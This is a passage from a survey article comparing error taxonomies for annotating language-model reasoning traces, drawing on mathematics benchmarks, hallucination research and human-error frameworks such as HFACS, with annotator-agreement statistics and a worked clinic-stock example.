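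One of the paper's examples shows the problem. The solution needs a product of sines, but GPT-4o inserted a detour through the formula for a sum of sines. Steps 8 to 15 all carry error labels, and the stated error type is contradiction of the facts. But the formula in step 9 is correct, steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly, and the first false value appears in step 12. Step 14 is a true remark that the detour doesn't help, and the final answer is right. The detour could just as well be classed as redundancy. Under the Durham rules, annotators would probably treat steps 8 to 11 as exploration and mark step 12 as an error.

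Most of these sets have no label for propagated errors. *PHANTOM RECALL*, which deals with logic puzzles, has two. A "cascading error" is a flawed premise carried forward from an earlier conclusion, and a "consequential error" is a conclusion that is wrong because its premise was flawed. Step 6 of the clinic trace would be both, since the first label describes the step's premise and the second describes its conclusion. The instructions include a preference order for steps that fit several definitions. When GPT-4o applied the scheme to 50 traces, it matched the human labels 71% of the time on average, but this figure doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

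### Separating logic from computing

*MathDebugger* is the best documented of these sets because its rules, worked examples and agreement scores are all public. Liang and colleagues built it to find errors in synthetic training data. It contains 4,000 questions, half of them deliberately faulty, and 2,000 model-written answers, 610 of them wrong. The answers are divided into a simple group, derived from grade-school problems, and a challenging group, from competition problems.

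The three types of answer error have these definitions:

- Logic: the reasoning itself is invalid. Examples are a wrong method, a flawed strategy and a failure to consider all the necessary cases.
- Computing: the strategy is sound, but the arithmetic, algebra or approximation goes wrong.
- Expression: the method and calculations are correct, but the answer is incomplete, ambiguous or ungrammatical, or has redundant or missing steps.

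To separate logic errors from computing errors, annotators look at the equation or expression that the model first set up. If it was wrong, they label the mistake a logic error. If it was right and the mistake came in evaluating it or substituting numbers, they label it a computing error. Annotators can check this in the written solution, so they don't have to guess whether the mistake came from a misunderstanding of the problem or a careless slip.

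When an answer contains several errors, annotators label only the earliest one that invalidates it. In one worked example, an answer starts from an equation that violates one of the problem's conditions and later adds 5, 5 and 2 to get 10. Annotators label the answer as a logic error and don't record the wrong sum. If an answer has two branches, with a violated constraint at step 3 of one and an arithmetic error at step 6 of the other, they label the error at step 3. The benchmark excludes items with independent errors that annotators can't reliably order.

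Barua and colleagues labelled the most critical mistake that led to the wrong answer, rather than the earliest error. The two rules often pick the same step, but in the Durham team's falling-body example, the earliest error isn't the one that determines the final number. The frequencies of error types in the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable, even where the category names match.

Two trained annotators labelled each *MathDebugger* item independently, and experts then settled the disagreements. The team reports agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that also works with more than two annotators:

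| Error type | Simple | Challenging | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Expression | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| Logic | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

The expression score for simple problems is based on only 15 items, so it could easily have been different. The fall in agreement on computing for harder problems is more likely to have come from one annotator missing a slip in a long calculation that the other found than from annotators swapping the computing and logic labels. A line of algebra in a harder problem can look like part of the set-up or part of the evaluation, but if annotators had mainly been swapping the two labels, agreement on logic should have dropped too, and it barely changed. Agreement on whether an answer was correct at all also fell, from 0.87 to 0.76, which is consistent with annotators missing slips.

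If that is right, a sharper definition of "computing" wouldn't help much. A calculator or a program that rechecks every line probably would.

The labels are also broad. Logic accounts for 52% of the wrong answers, computing for 38% and expression for 10%. A developer who learns that half of a model's errors are "logic" doesn't know whether the model misreads questions, picks the wrong formulas or draws bad inferences. Annotators don't argue over these distinctions because the rule doesn't require them to make any.

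Even with only three categories, language models often chose the wrong one. The most accurate model in the main comparison, o3, chose the right type for about 64% of the wrong answers, while always answering "logic" would have scored 52%. These are older models, so the result is better evidence of how hard the task was at the time than of what current models can do.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the labels help models fix errors. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o to correct each faulty item, once with the error type and once without it, and people judged the results.

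| Error type | DeepSeek-R1 without type | DeepSeek-R1 with type | GPT-4o without type | GPT-4o with type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 80.3% | 81.9% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Computing | 71.2% | 73.0% | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| Expression | 96.5% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% |

The 1.8-point gain for computing errors is statistically significant, but with 232 such errors it comes to about four more corrected answers per model. The largest gains were on faulty questions with missing conditions, where the label raised success by 3.5 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.7 for GPT-4o. That makes sense, because "lack of conditions" identifies the kind of repair needed, whereas a model given the label "computing" still has to search the whole calculation.

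### The clinic trace under two sets

*MathDebugger* gives the whole clinic trace one label, while Lee and Hockenmaier's criteria apply to each step. In the table, a step has utility if it belongs to a correct solution.

| Step | Liang and colleagues | Lee and Hockenmaier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. 480 vials | no label | passes all four |
| 2. 105 a week | logic | fails factuality and utility |
| 3. About 4.9 | no label | fails validity and utility |
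| 4. About 4.57 | no label | fails utility |
| 5. Keeps for a year | no label | fails utility, and factuality needs an outside source |
| 6. 4 full weeks | no label | fails utility |

The two sets classify the main error differently. Under *MathDebugger*'s rule, step 2 is a logic error because 15 x 7 is the wrong expression for a clinic that uses vials on six days. Under the survey's criteria, the same step passes validity, since 15 x 7 is 105, but fails factuality because it ignores a constraint in the query. A team that adds "logic" errors from one dataset to "validity" errors from another would count this mistake only in the first dataset.

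The division slip in step 3 appears only under the survey's criteria. It may also exclude the trace from *MathDebugger*, which keeps only answers with at most one typical error type. However, the worked example with the bad sum suggests that the trace would stay in, labelled as a logic error, so the two rules seem somewhat inconsistent.

Utility flags five of the six steps. It is a good indicator that the trace is heading for a wrong answer, but it does little to locate the original mistake, because it also flags the correct division in step 4.

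The largest difference appears in the corrected trace, which answers 5 but keeps the remark about shelf life. In *MathDebugger*, the remark could only count as a redundant step, which is an expression error, the mildest category. Under the survey's criteria, it is a factual claim that someone needs to check. The survey's treatment is clearly better for a manager deciding whether to use old stock.

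### Why mathematics annotators agree

Kappas of 0.70 to 0.91 are high for labelling traces, partly because people can check the steps. Two annotators who disagree about 480 / 105, for example, can settle it in seconds. Nwadike and colleagues recommend testing validity with explicit checks, such as verifying arithmetic or running a proof checker, instead of judging whether a step looks plausible.

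The problems also have known answers. *MathDebugger*'s annotators had to solve each problem before looking for an error, so they compared the trace with a solution they understood. They were science and engineering students with strong mathematics results.

The team removed items whose errors had no clear order and excluded the work of annotators who fell below 90% accuracy against the final labels. If the published kappas were calculated from the remaining data, this selection also inflated them, as it did Zheng and colleagues' agreement rates.

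Annotators can disagree about errors even in mathematics. In *ErrorRadar*, educators with graduate degrees scored below 70% against the reference labels at both locating and categorising errors, and they did worse at categorising. Three of its five categories (reasoning, knowledge and misinterpretation) mostly fall under *MathDebugger*'s logic category. The two papers use different measures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that *MathDebugger*'s high agreement comes partly from having few categories and a rule for separating the two that are hardest to tell apart.

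Annotators also agree less about whether a step was needed. Lee and Hockenmaier call coherence inherently subjective and give the example of a trivial statement, "A part of something is present in that something", which one dataset counts as a necessary step and another as an unnecessary one. Xia and colleagues found a similar problem with redundancy. Their largest scorer reached 92.8 at telling invalid steps from valid ones but only 67.3 at finding redundant steps, on a scale where guessing scores 50. They attribute the lower score to the ambiguity of redundancy.

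### What the mathematics categories leave out

Missing steps are the hardest errors to annotate because there is no text to label. *ROSCOE* scores them automatically by checking whether each step in a reference solution has a similar step in the model's solution. This can penalise a model for taking a different but valid route. Without a reference solution, annotators have to decide how much a reader can fill in, which depends on the reader.

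Wrong framing is a related problem. The mathematics sets have ways to describe a misread question, but their categories mostly presuppose that the question is valid. To generate faulty questions, the *MathDebugger* team gave language models sample problems. One describes a rectangle 10 metres long and 5 metres wide with a perimeter of 50 metres, and asks for the area. A model that multiplies 10 by 5 calculates correctly but fails to reject a contradictory problem. Liang and colleagues have a category for faulty questions but none for traces that accept them, because they kept only answers to valid questions. Outside mathematics, users often ask questions that contain a false assumption, so a general taxonomy needs a label for traces that accept one.

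Claims about the outside world also fit these sets poorly. *ErrorRadar*'s knowledge category covers applying relevant knowledge to a school problem, and *MathDebugger* has no category for outside facts. The survey's wider version of factuality covers them, but Lee and Hockenmaier note that only trivia-like facts are easy to verify by searching, while subtle common-sense knowledge remains difficult. The claim about shelf life falls between these two kinds, since the answer depends on which vials the clinic stocks.

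The categories barely cover tool use. Some answers in *MathDebugger* include programs, and it counts faulty program steps as computing errors. This conflicts with its main rule when a program runs correctly but contains the wrong formula, which the main rule would treat as a logic error. An agent can also call the wrong tool, misread a result or report an action that never happened. Nwadike and colleagues suggest replaying tool calls to check them, which would catch an invented result but not a poor choice of tool.

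The hardest cases are tasks without a checkable answer. *MathDebugger*'s annotators first solve the problem, then look for the first departure from a correct line of reasoning. The easiest way to measure a step's utility is to have a model continue from it many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Neither method works for a trace that ends in advice about whether to change jobs, because two sensible people might reach different conclusions by equally sound reasoning. Annotators could still check such a trace for contradictions and false statements, but they would have no correct solution to use in judging which omissions mattered.

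## Error categories from hallucination research

None of the mathematics categories is a good fit for claims about the outside world, such as the claim in step 5 that the vials keep for a year. Hallucination research has dealt with such claims from the beginning. Most of its categories describe how a statement relates to evidence, which may be a document, the user's question or general knowledge.

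### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

In machine translation, where the term "hallucination" came into use, it meant a translation unrelated to the source text, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). Researchers working on automatic summaries then adopted it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted any part of a summary that the input document doesn't support, even if it is true. They divided these into two kinds:

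- An intrinsic hallucination uses material from the document but misrepresents it.
- An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document doesn't contain.

One of their articles reports that Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A model's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan appears in the article, but not as a former mayor, so this error is intrinsic. Another summary called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

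Later surveys use a slightly different test. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines a hallucination as intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it can't be verified against the source. Some cases change category under this definition. For example, the article never mentions whether Khan had once been mayor, so "former London mayor" is arguably extrinsic.

An extrinsic hallucination can be true. Maynez's team had annotators mark hallucinations in summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four models and by BBC journalists. Of the journalists' summaries, 73.1% contained an extrinsic hallucination, a higher share than for any of the models. The journalists were presumably adding correct background, while over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were false. Counting extrinsic hallucinations as errors would therefore rate the journalists below the models.

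### True to the source or true of the world

The other main division is between faithfulness and factuality. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks are built, defines both in terms of evidence, which can support a statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined. A statement is faithful if it is supported by a source that the model received or retrieved, and factual if it is consistent with world knowledge at a given time.

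A statement can be factual without being faithful to its source, or the reverse. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that says water is odorless is factual but unfaithful, and one that repeats the passage's claim is faithful but false.

Unfortunately, researchers use all these words in conflicting ways:

- Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, use "factuality" for truth to the article, which most others call faithfulness.
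- *HalluLens* (2025) defines extrinsic hallucinations as statements that are inconsistent with the model's training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) also ties the word to training data.
- *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes intrinsic hallucinations as arising from internal inconsistency.
- *FEQA* (2020) uses "hallucination" only for information that is absent from the source, and "contradiction" for information that conflicts with it.
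- Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *Halluscoring 2026*, describe annotation rules under which a false claim counts as a hallucination only if the model presents it as fact. A wrong answer given with hesitation is an ordinary error.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) concludes that the field has no consensus definition of hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that comparing results across benchmarks therefore partly means comparing their definitions.

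The training-data definition is especially hard for annotators to apply because they can't search a model's training data. *HalluLens* bases its extrinsic tests on Wikipedia, which works for questions about well-documented subjects but wouldn't help much with a question about an unnamed clinic's vials. A codebook for reasoning traces would do better to avoid "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" and use labels such as "contradicts the question" and "not in the question".

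### Three kinds of typology

Belikova and Rykov sort the benchmarks' label sets into three kinds.

**Binary and coarse** label sets record whether a text contains a hallucination, sometimes with a rough degree such as minor or major. They are enough for filtering out bad responses, but they don't distinguish between contradictions, unsupported additions, swapped names and invalid inferences.

**Evidence-relation** sets classify statements by how they relate to their evidence. RAGTruth, a benchmark for systems that answer from retrieved documents, separates conflict with the documents from baseless information and marks each as evident or subtle. ANAH has labels for contradictory and unverifiable sentences, plus "No Fact" for sentences with nothing to check. The "No Fact" label would suit reasoning-trace steps that make no claim.

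Task-specific error categories describe the form of the mistake. For example, FAVA-Bench has categories for wrong entities, wrong relations and invented content, and TofuEval, which covers dialogue summaries, has one for opinions stated as fact.

Categories from different sets match only loosely. Belikova and Rykov find at least six names for unsupported additions, including "Baseless Information", "Out-of-Article" and "Unwanted Extrinsic". But an "Out-of-Article" statement in Pagnoni's set may be true, while an "Unwanted Extrinsic" statement in Bao's set must also be non-factual. Adding the two counts would therefore mix true statements with false ones.

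### A linguistic typology

The best-documented task-specific set is FRANK, which Pagnoni and colleagues built in 2021 for summaries of news articles. It is based on linguistics, in particular the idea of a semantic frame, which describes an event or state by its predicate (what happened) and its participants. One of their sample texts says that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. The seven categories are:

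- Predicate: the wrong event or relation ("rejected" instead of "approved").
- Entity: the wrong participant (a COVID-19 vaccine instead of the Ebola one).
- Circumstance: the wrong time, place or manner (approval in 2014).
- Coreference: a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing or to nothing.
- Discourse link: a wrong connection between statements, such as reversed order or a false cause.
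- Out of article: information that the article doesn't contain.
- Grammar: a sentence too garbled to have a clear meaning.

Three crowd workers labelled each of 4,942 sentences. They first decided whether a sentence was factual and then, if it wasn't, chose the error categories. Kappa was 0.58 for the first decision and 0.39 for the second, counting only sentences that all three had called not factual. Those sentences probably contain the more obvious errors, so agreement on the type of a borderline error may well be lower.

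Pagnoni and colleagues also compared the crowd's majority vote with an expert's labels and found a kappa of 0.86. The two results are compatible because a majority vote removes much of the noise in individual labels. A team that can afford three annotators per sentence might get good labels this way, but the 0.86 doesn't predict how closely any one annotator will match another.

When two annotators marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error 69.7% of the time. Typically, a pronoun referred to nobody in the summary, but someone who had just read the article could easily fill in the name from memory. Pagnoni and colleagues blame the annotators rather than the category, but if trained annotators keep overlooking a category's errors, that is a problem either way. Annotators also often confused predicate errors with out-of-article errors because they disagreed about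 whether they could check a relation against the article, which is also what separates intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations.

Annotators put only about 1% of the errors in "other", which Pagnoni and colleagues take as evidence that the typology is complete. But this count excludes sentences on which all three annotators chose different categories, and an error that fits no category well is likely to cause such disagreement. Coverage also depended on the material. Discourse errors were almost absent from one of the two datasets, which had single-sentence summaries.

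### Agreement and the fineness of the question

The table lists agreement scores for six sets of annotations, roughly from highest to lowest. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve error types for models that answer questions about images, from misread text and wrong colours to logical and calculation errors.

| Source | What annotators decided | Agreement | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
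| Alansari and colleagues, HalluScore data | hallucinated or not | 0.94 to 0.98 | Cohen's kappa |
| Alansari and colleagues, HalluTruthQA data | hallucinated or not | 0.92 | Cohen's kappa |
| | broad type | 0.86 | |
| | fine type | 0.80 | |
| Maynez and colleagues | each word faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic | 0.67 to 0.73 | Fleiss' kappa |
| Bao and colleagues | consistent or unwanted | 0.748 | Krippendorff's alpha, after discussion |
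| | consistent or benign, against unwanted | 0.679 | |
| | the same, with "questionable" as a third class | 0.58 | |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | factual or not | 0.58 | Fleiss' kappa |
| | one of eight categories, including "other" | 0.39 | |
| Jin and colleagues | whether existing labels of twelve types are right | 66% to 76% | pairwise agreement, not corrected for chance |

In every study where annotators answered both coarse and fine questions, they agreed less on the finer ones. The studies used different tasks, annotators and measures, so this pattern doesn't come from a controlled comparison. HalluTruthQA comes closest to a fair test because its three agreement scores use the same measure on the same 4,000 Arabic questions and answers. The drop there was fairly small.

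Comparisons between studies show that other factors affect annotator agreement more than the number of categories does. Annotators agreed more on HalluTruthQA's fine types (0.80) than Pagnoni's crowd workers did on a yes-or-no question (0.58). The most likely reason is that the Arabic datasets have short factual questions with verified answers, which annotators could compare with each response. The same pattern appears in mathematics, where annotators also had a known answer to work from.

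Bao and colleagues used much harder material: summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Most of their eleven annotators were experts in hallucination detection. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", the labels include "benign", for additions that a reader would accept because they are true or sensible, and "questionable", for cases that people may judge differently. They scored each summary by the worst label that an annotator gave to any part of it.

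In the first round, when the annotators worked alone, alpha was as low as 0. The scores in the table come from after they discussed their disagreements, with encouragement to keep their labels if they were confident. These scores show that experts can often settle a dispute by talking, which is useful for producing a dataset, but not that a newcomer with the same codebook would assign the same labels.

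*HalluScope* reports agreement figures that are weak after correction for chance. Three people judged whether the labels a language model had generated for each of 100 samples were correct. Two of them approved 80 samples and the third approved 76. The two who approved 80 agreed on 76% of samples, but chance agreement for them is 68%, so their kappa is 0.25. Another pair agreed on 66%, which gives a kappa of about 0.01. The published figures also imply that all three approved the labels for only 54 samples.

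This was a strict test, because the benchmark's samples contain 4.6 marked passages on average, and a single disputed label could make a whole sample fail. Jin and colleagues say that the annotators mostly agreed on which passages were wrong but differed on the type of error, for example whether a wrong number was misread from the image or miscalculated. An annotator who sees only the wrong number may be unable to tell which happened.

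Error types that people dispute can still be somewhat useful. Jin and colleagues gave a model four rounds of feedback on its answers to 733 questions. Its accuracy reached 77.6% when the feedback marked the faulty passages and included instructions for correcting them. When the feedback also named the error types and gave instructions specific to each type, accuracy reached 79.4%, or 13 more correct answers. On a separate test of image descriptions, adding the types didn't help the same model.

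Some disagreement is only about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov examined a dataset in which several annotators had marked the same outputs. In 22% of the pairs of markings that differed, one annotator had marked the same places as the other but more narrowly. Annotators who label whole steps avoid this problem, but a step sometimes contains two errors.

### When every sentence has support

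Checking an argument takes more than checking each statement against its evidence. Suppose the clinic model had written, "The clinic has 12 boxes and works six days a week, so it uses 15 vials a day." The problem states all three facts, so an annotator who checks the sentence clause by clause will find full support for it. But the daily use doesn't follow from the number of boxes and working days. A supported step can also be irrelevant, such as when a model has already worked out the weekly use and then writes that the clinic closes one day a week.

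Hallucination researchers tend to fit logical errors into categories designed for checking text against evidence. *Large Language Models Hallucination* classifies them as faithfulness errors, alongside ignored instructions and contradicted context. FRANK's discourse link category covers false causal connections, but only as departures from the source article. A developer would want to know whether a model made a bad inference or misquoted a document, because the two need different repairs, and a shared category hides which one occurred.

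In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) described REVEAL, a dataset of reasoning steps from language models' answers to open-domain questions. Each step is labelled separately for relevance, attribution (whether evidence passages support it) and logical correctness. The sentence about the boxes would pass on attribution and fail on logic. The drawback is that annotators must make several decisions about every step, as they do with Lee and Hockenmaier's criteria.

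Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested the logic of whole traces in *Beg to Differ*. They removed the final answer from traces on multiple-choice questions and asked annotators which option the remaining text supported, or whether it was inconclusive. If the annotators' choice differs from the model's, the reasoning doesn't support the answer, even if the answer is right. Across 72 annotations, kappa was 0.70 for the choice of option, 0.53 for whether the trace contained enough information and 0.39 for whether it was logically coherent. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking annotators which answer a trace supports gets more consistent responses than asking whether the trace is logical.

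Ovalle and colleagues' error list also has separate entries for support and logic. "Unsupported claims" and "ambiguous facts" concern evidence, "illogical leap" covers conclusions that don't follow, and "irrelevant/excessive content" covers material the answer doesn't need. When a language model applied the list to a much larger set of traces, unsupported claims made up 23% of the errors, ambiguous facts 24%, and illogical leaps 18%. They infer that models have more trouble grounding their claims than reasoning logically.

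The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The questions mostly test recall of facts, and under the list's definitions even a true fact counts as unsupported if the trace gives no evidence for it. In one published example, the statement that Africa has the highest population growth rate is flagged because the trace cites no data. A model answering from memory will make many such statements. In the same example, the judging model records the trace's conclusion as option A, although the reasoning in the trace rejects A and supports D, and the judge's own explanation describes D. The judge chose the same option as the human annotators in 62.5% of the cases where the annotators had agreed with each other.

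### Steps 2 and 5 of the clinic trace

Step 2 ("Fifteen a day is 105 a week") conflicts with the problem, which gives six working days. Step 5 ("Such vials keep for a year, so expiry does not matter") adds information that is not in the problem.

| Categories | Step 2 | Step 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic or extrinsic, relative to the problem | intrinsic | extrinsic |
| *HalluLens* | intrinsic | extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data |
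| Factuality, relative to the world | no outside fact to check | depends on the vials |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | entity or circumstance | out of article |
| Bao and colleagues | unwanted (intrinsic) | benign if true, unwanted (extrinsic) if false |
| Jin and colleagues | query misunderstanding or logical error | knowledge error, if false |
| Ovalle and colleagues | illogical leap | unsupported claim |

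Under most of the sets, step 2 counts as some kind of conflict with the problem. Ovalle's list has no category for this, since its "conflicting facts" must conflict with each other inside the trace. The nearest fit is an illogical leap, which includes reliance on unstated assumptions such as a seven-day week. Their test with the hidden answer wouldn't catch the mistake, because someone who read steps 1 to 5 would conclude that the stock lasts 4 full weeks, which is what the model answered.

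Three of the seven rows depend on whether the claim in step 5 is true. Annotators can't tell without knowing which vials the clinic stocks, so the only label they can confidently assign is "Not in the problem."

Separate labels for support and logic also show what kind of mistake step 2 is. The step contradicts the problem, but its multiplication is correct, which suggests that the model misread the problem. If the model had written "Fifteen a day for six days is 90, plus a spare day's 15, so 105", the premises about the clinic would be right and the reasoning wrong. Step 5 also fails on support, not logic, so looking up the shelf life would fix it.

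## Error categories from research on human error

Hallucination categories record that step 2 of the clinic trace conflicts with the problem, but they don't explain why the model wrote it. Human error researchers have long tried to explain why people make errors, mostly studying pilots, plant operators and medical staff. They classify what went wrong in a person's mind and, separately, the circumstances that made the error likely.

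### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial operators, distinguished three levels of performance. Skill-based performance is practised and needs little conscious attention. In rule-based performance, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule of the form "if X, do Y". Knowledge-based performance is slow reasoning about a situation the person has no rule for.

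The psychologist James Reason built on these levels in his 1990 book *Human Error*. His classification depends on what the person intended. Suppose a stock clerk at the clinic writes down a weekly use of 105 vials:

- Slip: the clerk means to multiply by six but types 7 out of habit.
- Lapse: the clerk reads that the clinic works six days a week and forgets it before doing the sum.
- Mistake: the clerk does exactly what they planned, but the plan is wrong. They may apply a rule that doesn't fit this clinic (multiply daily use by seven), or work out a faulty method because they have never planned stock before.
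- Violation: the clerk knows that the clinic requires a check against the rota and deliberately skips it.

Slips and lapses belong to Rasmussen's skill-based level, and mistakes belong to the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. The stock sheet shows 105 whichever type of error the clerk made, so an investigator would have to interview the clerk or watch them work to identify the type.

In the 1990s, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel separated the visible form of an error from its inferred cause. He called the form the "phenotype" and the cause the "genotype", terms he borrowed from genetics. A phenotype might be an action that someone left out, repeated or did too early. The genotype is the mental process that supposedly produced it. The same form can have several causes, and vice versa, so an observer can't infer the cause from the form alone.

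### The four levels of HFACS

The most widely tested scheme of this kind is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for the US Navy and Marine Corps. It turns Reason's theory of accidents into 19 categories on four levels, each of which is supposed to influence the level below:

- Organisational influences (three categories): resources, climate and processes.
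- Unsafe supervision (four categories), such as failing to correct a known problem.
- Preconditions for unsafe acts (seven categories), such as fatigue, poor communication and the physical environment.
- Unsafe acts (five categories): skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors, routine violations and exceptional violations.

Decision errors roughly correspond to Reason's mistakes. In *Human Error and General Aviation Accidents*, Wiegmann, Faaborg and colleagues (2005) count poor flying technique as a skill-based error, along with slips and lapses. A violation is routine if it is habitual and the authorities tolerate it, like driving slightly above the speed limit, and exceptional if it is out of character and nobody condones it.

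### Agreement falls from levels to categories

*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) is the largest test of agreement on the original 19 categories. It isn't independent, since Shappell, one of the two developers of HFACS, was a thesis adviser, and both developers co-authored the published version (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). After a two-day course, 125 safety professionals assigned categories to 95 short statements about causes of real accidents. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 for the four levels and 0.67 for the 19 categories.

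In Olsen's independent test, *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), air traffic controllers and human factors specialists who had trained themselves from a workbook classified military air traffic incidents. The table shows raw agreement, with Olsen's figures taken from Ergai.

| Coders | Four levels | Categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ergai, 125 safety professionals | 84.8% | 68.7% |
| Olsen, 4 air traffic controllers | 64.8% | 36.1% |
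| Olsen, 3 human factors specialists | 56.4% | 34.5% |

Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested an Australian military version with 11 coders and found about 40% agreement. (This figure is for agreement on categories in Ergai's table, but for agreement on levels in Ergai's text.) The coders also had to find the causes in accident reports before classifying them.

Ergai's coders had an easier job because they received causes that had already been identified, and the research team had chosen five statements to represent each category. Real accidents don't provide equal numbers of clear examples for every category. Ergai's results therefore show what trained people can do with clear material. A small team with a codebook and no training course would probably get results closer to Olsen's.

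In Ergai's results, alpha ranged from 0.82 for the physical environment to 0.46 for decision errors, and was only 0.56 for skill-based errors. In one statement, a forklift driver underestimated the weight of a container and the forklift tipped over. All the coders called this an unsafe act, but 73% chose perceptual error, 20% decision error and 7% skill-based error. The statement doesn't contain enough detail to tell whether the driver misjudged the weight by eye or made a bad plan.

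When 59 of the coders repeated the task two weeks later, their average agreement with their own earlier answers on decision errors was 63%. This suggests that the inconsistency comes partly from the category or the statements, not only from differences between coders.

Guesswork about mental states can't fully explain the low agreement, though. Three of the four supervision categories had alphas of only 0.49 to 0.53. The adverse mental states category had a higher alpha, 0.68, perhaps because coders can handle psychological categories when a statement names the state outright, as in one about a supervisor who was "mentally tired".

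The developers' own figures are higher. In Wiegmann and colleagues' study of 14,436 accidents in small aircraft, at least two flight instructors, each with about 16 hours of training, classified the causes of each accident. They agreed more than 85% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance. Judging by the published counts, about two-thirds of the labels were skill-based errors, so chance agreement would be around 50% and kappa roughly 0.7. The raters couldn't separate routine from exceptional violations because the accident narratives lacked the necessary information, so the team merged the two categories.

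### The dispute over reliability

*Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable agreement. It found that agreement was higher when coders had more training and when organisations changed the framework less.

Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that only six of the 14 papers had tested agreement specifically, and that five of the six found HFACS unreliable. The review had listed three of those five as reliable. All three tested the US Department of Defense's version, which adds nearly 150 detailed "nanocodes" below the categories:

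- O'Connor, in *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense* HFACS, tested 123 coders.
- O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, had 22 military officers classify what they learned from an interview about a real incident.
- O'Connor and Walker (2011) divided 204 students into 30 mock investigation boards.

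Overall agreement in these studies was acceptable, but Burnham points out that this came largely from coders agreeing on which nanocodes didn't apply. If two coders each pick 5 of 147 codes for an accident and have none in common, they still agree on the 137 codes that neither picked. That is 93% agreement, although kappa is slightly below 0. Percent agreement can be inflated in the same way when annotators tick every applicable category for a reasoning step.

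Shappell replied that nanocodes aren't part of HFACS. Organisations write their own to suit their work, and he argued that if agreement is poor they should use fewer nanocodes rather than abandon the framework. This is a fair defence of the 19 categories against the three military tests. But it doesn't answer Burnham's other point, that of the three remaining tests in the review, two found the original framework unreliable and the third had only two raters. Shappell responded with Ergai and colleagues' newer results, which support his case mainly for coders who had classroom training and worked from ready-made statements.

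In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, a later study by both developers and others, three trained analysts classified observations from heart operations at two hospital systems. The material was messier, and agreement was intermediate, with kappas of 0.635 and 0.642.

### Revising a surgical tool

Surgeons have developed a smaller scheme for errors that don't involve technical skill. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* (Ey, Kollias and colleagues, 2024) describes this scheme, SICNESS, which has four categories: communication and teamwork, decision-making, situational awareness, and leadership. Two reviewers applied it to summaries of 412 surgical patient deaths from 2012. The team then revised the tool and tried it on about 430 deaths from 2019.

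The revision added 50 examples of errors, which the team drew from the first pilot and had a panel of experts approve. It also distinguished primary errors from the resultant errors they cause, because reviewers had agreed less on cases with several errors. For example, a junior doctor mistakes a flesh-destroying infection for a milder one and so doesn't call the consultant urgently. The missed diagnosis is a primary error of situational awareness, and the failure to call is a resultant error of communication, so a communication workshop probably wouldn't prevent a repeat.

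| Judgement | Kappa, first pilot | Kappa, second pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a non-technical error? | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Communication and teamwork | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Decision-making | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Situational awareness | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Leadership | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Overall agreement | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Overall agreement is lower than the other scores because both reviewers must agree on whether there was an error, its category and the number of categories involved. Ey and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new examples and describe the fall in agreement on situational awareness as unexpected. However, the second pilot also had different cases and a different second reviewer, so the revision may not have caused either change. Based on the published confidence intervals, the rise in overall agreement and the fall for situational awareness are about equally well supported, each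 being roughly twice its standard error. Reporting only the overall score would have hidden that agreement on one of the four categories had probably got worse.

The distinction between primary and resultant errors is similar to the one between new and propagated errors in a trace. Surgical reviewers adopted it for much the same practical reason, which is some evidence that the distinction isn't specific to mathematics.

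### Which categories go with deaths

Wiegmann and colleagues also tested whether their categories were related to harm. They compared 3,256 fatal and 11,180 non-fatal US accidents from 1990 to 2000 to which the crew had contributed. They counted each category at most once per accident.

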